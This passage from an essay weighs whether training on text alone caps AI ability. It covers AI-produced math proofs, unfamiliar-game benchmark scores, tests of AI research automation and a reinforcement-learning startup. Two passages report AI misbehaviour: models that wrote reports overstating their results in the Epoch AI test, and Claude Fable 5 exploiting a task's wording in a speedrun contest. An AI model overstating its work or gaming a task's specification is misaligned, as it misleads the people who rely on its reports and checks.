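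OpenAI published the Unique Games proof on October 6 as one of more than 370 results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model that produced them only as an internal frontier model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that training began on August 28 and that by September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the October results came from a single prompt, in contrast to Alpöge's long collaboration with Claude. The Unique Games proof has a Lean version, but some of the other results do not, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats a warning from OpenAI's own files that those "could have issues".

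The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reproduces her first reactions. She found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations and gaps that she could fill only by asking an AI model. But she also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built up from smaller copies of itself, which was neither of the two codes that researchers in the field would have expected. (A code here is a way of writing information with redundancy, so that a quick test can detect errors.)

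That is close to what Roitblat predicted models could not do. It is also close to skill discovery, which none of the experiments with simulated experts required. People still supplied the question and decades of partial results, and some of them were still making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own after rumors of the AI proof reached one of them, Dor Minzer, on September 11.

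When the Riemann proof came out, Aaronson (2026) made fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots" in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The phrase, from 2021, refers to language models that merely string together pieces of their training text. The joke is fair, since there was nowhere to copy these proofs from.

### Unfamiliar games and open-ended research

Progress has also been fast outside mathematics. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's posts *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

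It is hard to say how much of this rise came from reinforcement learning. The models had changed in many ways since March, and developers could by then have trained them on similar games. The software around a model also affects its score. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with no change to the model. The official setup had deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game. The new setup kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead of deleting it.

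Models have done much worse at inventing research methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI let two models spend thousands of dollars on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores don't show that they could have invented it.

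Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, then had those researchers judge the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second model, running in different software, failed in the same ways. Two questions is a very small sample, and the researchers may have been harsh on papers that competed with their own work, but these limits probably don't explain the whole result.

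These tasks gave the agents some feedback, because they could run experiments. But the agents had to decide which experiments were worth running and what the results meant, and no program could check those judgments. Models do better when the goal is a single number. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Claude Fable 5 beat the best existing solution, but it also exploited the wording of the task. A checker rewards any solution that passes, including ones its designers would have rejected.

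Both research tests used older models than those that produced the autumn's proofs, and two months is a long time at the current pace of progress. The results show a gap between checkable and open-ended work in the summer and early autumn of 2026, but they don't show that it will last.

### What the results prove about the ceiling claim

None of these systems learned from text alone, which limits what their successes can prove.

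The claim that training on text cannot, even in principle, produce human-level intelligence depends on text lacking necessary information. This premise looks false in mathematics, because proofs follow from published axioms and the proof checker Lean only checks whether an argument is valid. Training with a checker helped the models find proofs without adding any facts about the world. The premise may still be true in medicine or engineering.

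The results don't settle whether a model that has only been pretrained could match such achievements *in practice*. Nobody has shown such a model doing anything comparable. The leading developers all pay for reinforcement learning as well, which they would be unlikely to do if more text worked equally well. This is some evidence for a practical limit, but reinforcement learning could also be the cheaper of two methods that both work.

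The evidence strongly supports the view that text is *insufficient alone but adequate as a start*. Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, but in mathematics it has now turned out very well. *Toward General-Purpose AI* held that later training cannot add abstraction, which is hard to reconcile with a new kind of code in the Unique Games proof. The proofs are consistent with Silver and Sutton's joint claim that a system needs to test ideas for itself to get beyond existing knowledge, since they came from systems that had practiced on checked results, roughly as the two recommended.

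The best systems, trained on both text and results, have surpassed nearly all people at discovery in one field. But in research without a checker, they have so far tested below the people they would have to replace.

### Starting again without human data

David Silver has left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to find out whether a system can do without human text. The company wants to build systems that would learn from their own experience by reinforcement learning. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls these systems "superlearners" and describes the company as "anti-LLM" (LLM stands for large language model). Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that investors value the company at $5 billion and that it plans to reach superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games. Its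 new cofounders include veterans of DeepMind and the AI company InstaDeep. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

These announcements describe money, staff and computers, but no systems or test results, so AlphaGo Zero is still the best evidence for the approach.

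The hard part will be finding other environments that can replace Go. AlphaGo Zero could learn from random play because every game had a winner. A system that starts with no knowledge in a chemistry laboratory or a simulated economy might act for a very long time before it earned a reward. Somebody would also have to build the simulation, and Sutton himself has called simulations of the physical world microscopic compared with the real world.

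If Silver succeeds, he will have shown that human-level intelligence doesn't require human text, but not that text is insufficient. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human games, but the earlier AlphaGo, which was first trained on human games, had already beaten Lee Sedol.
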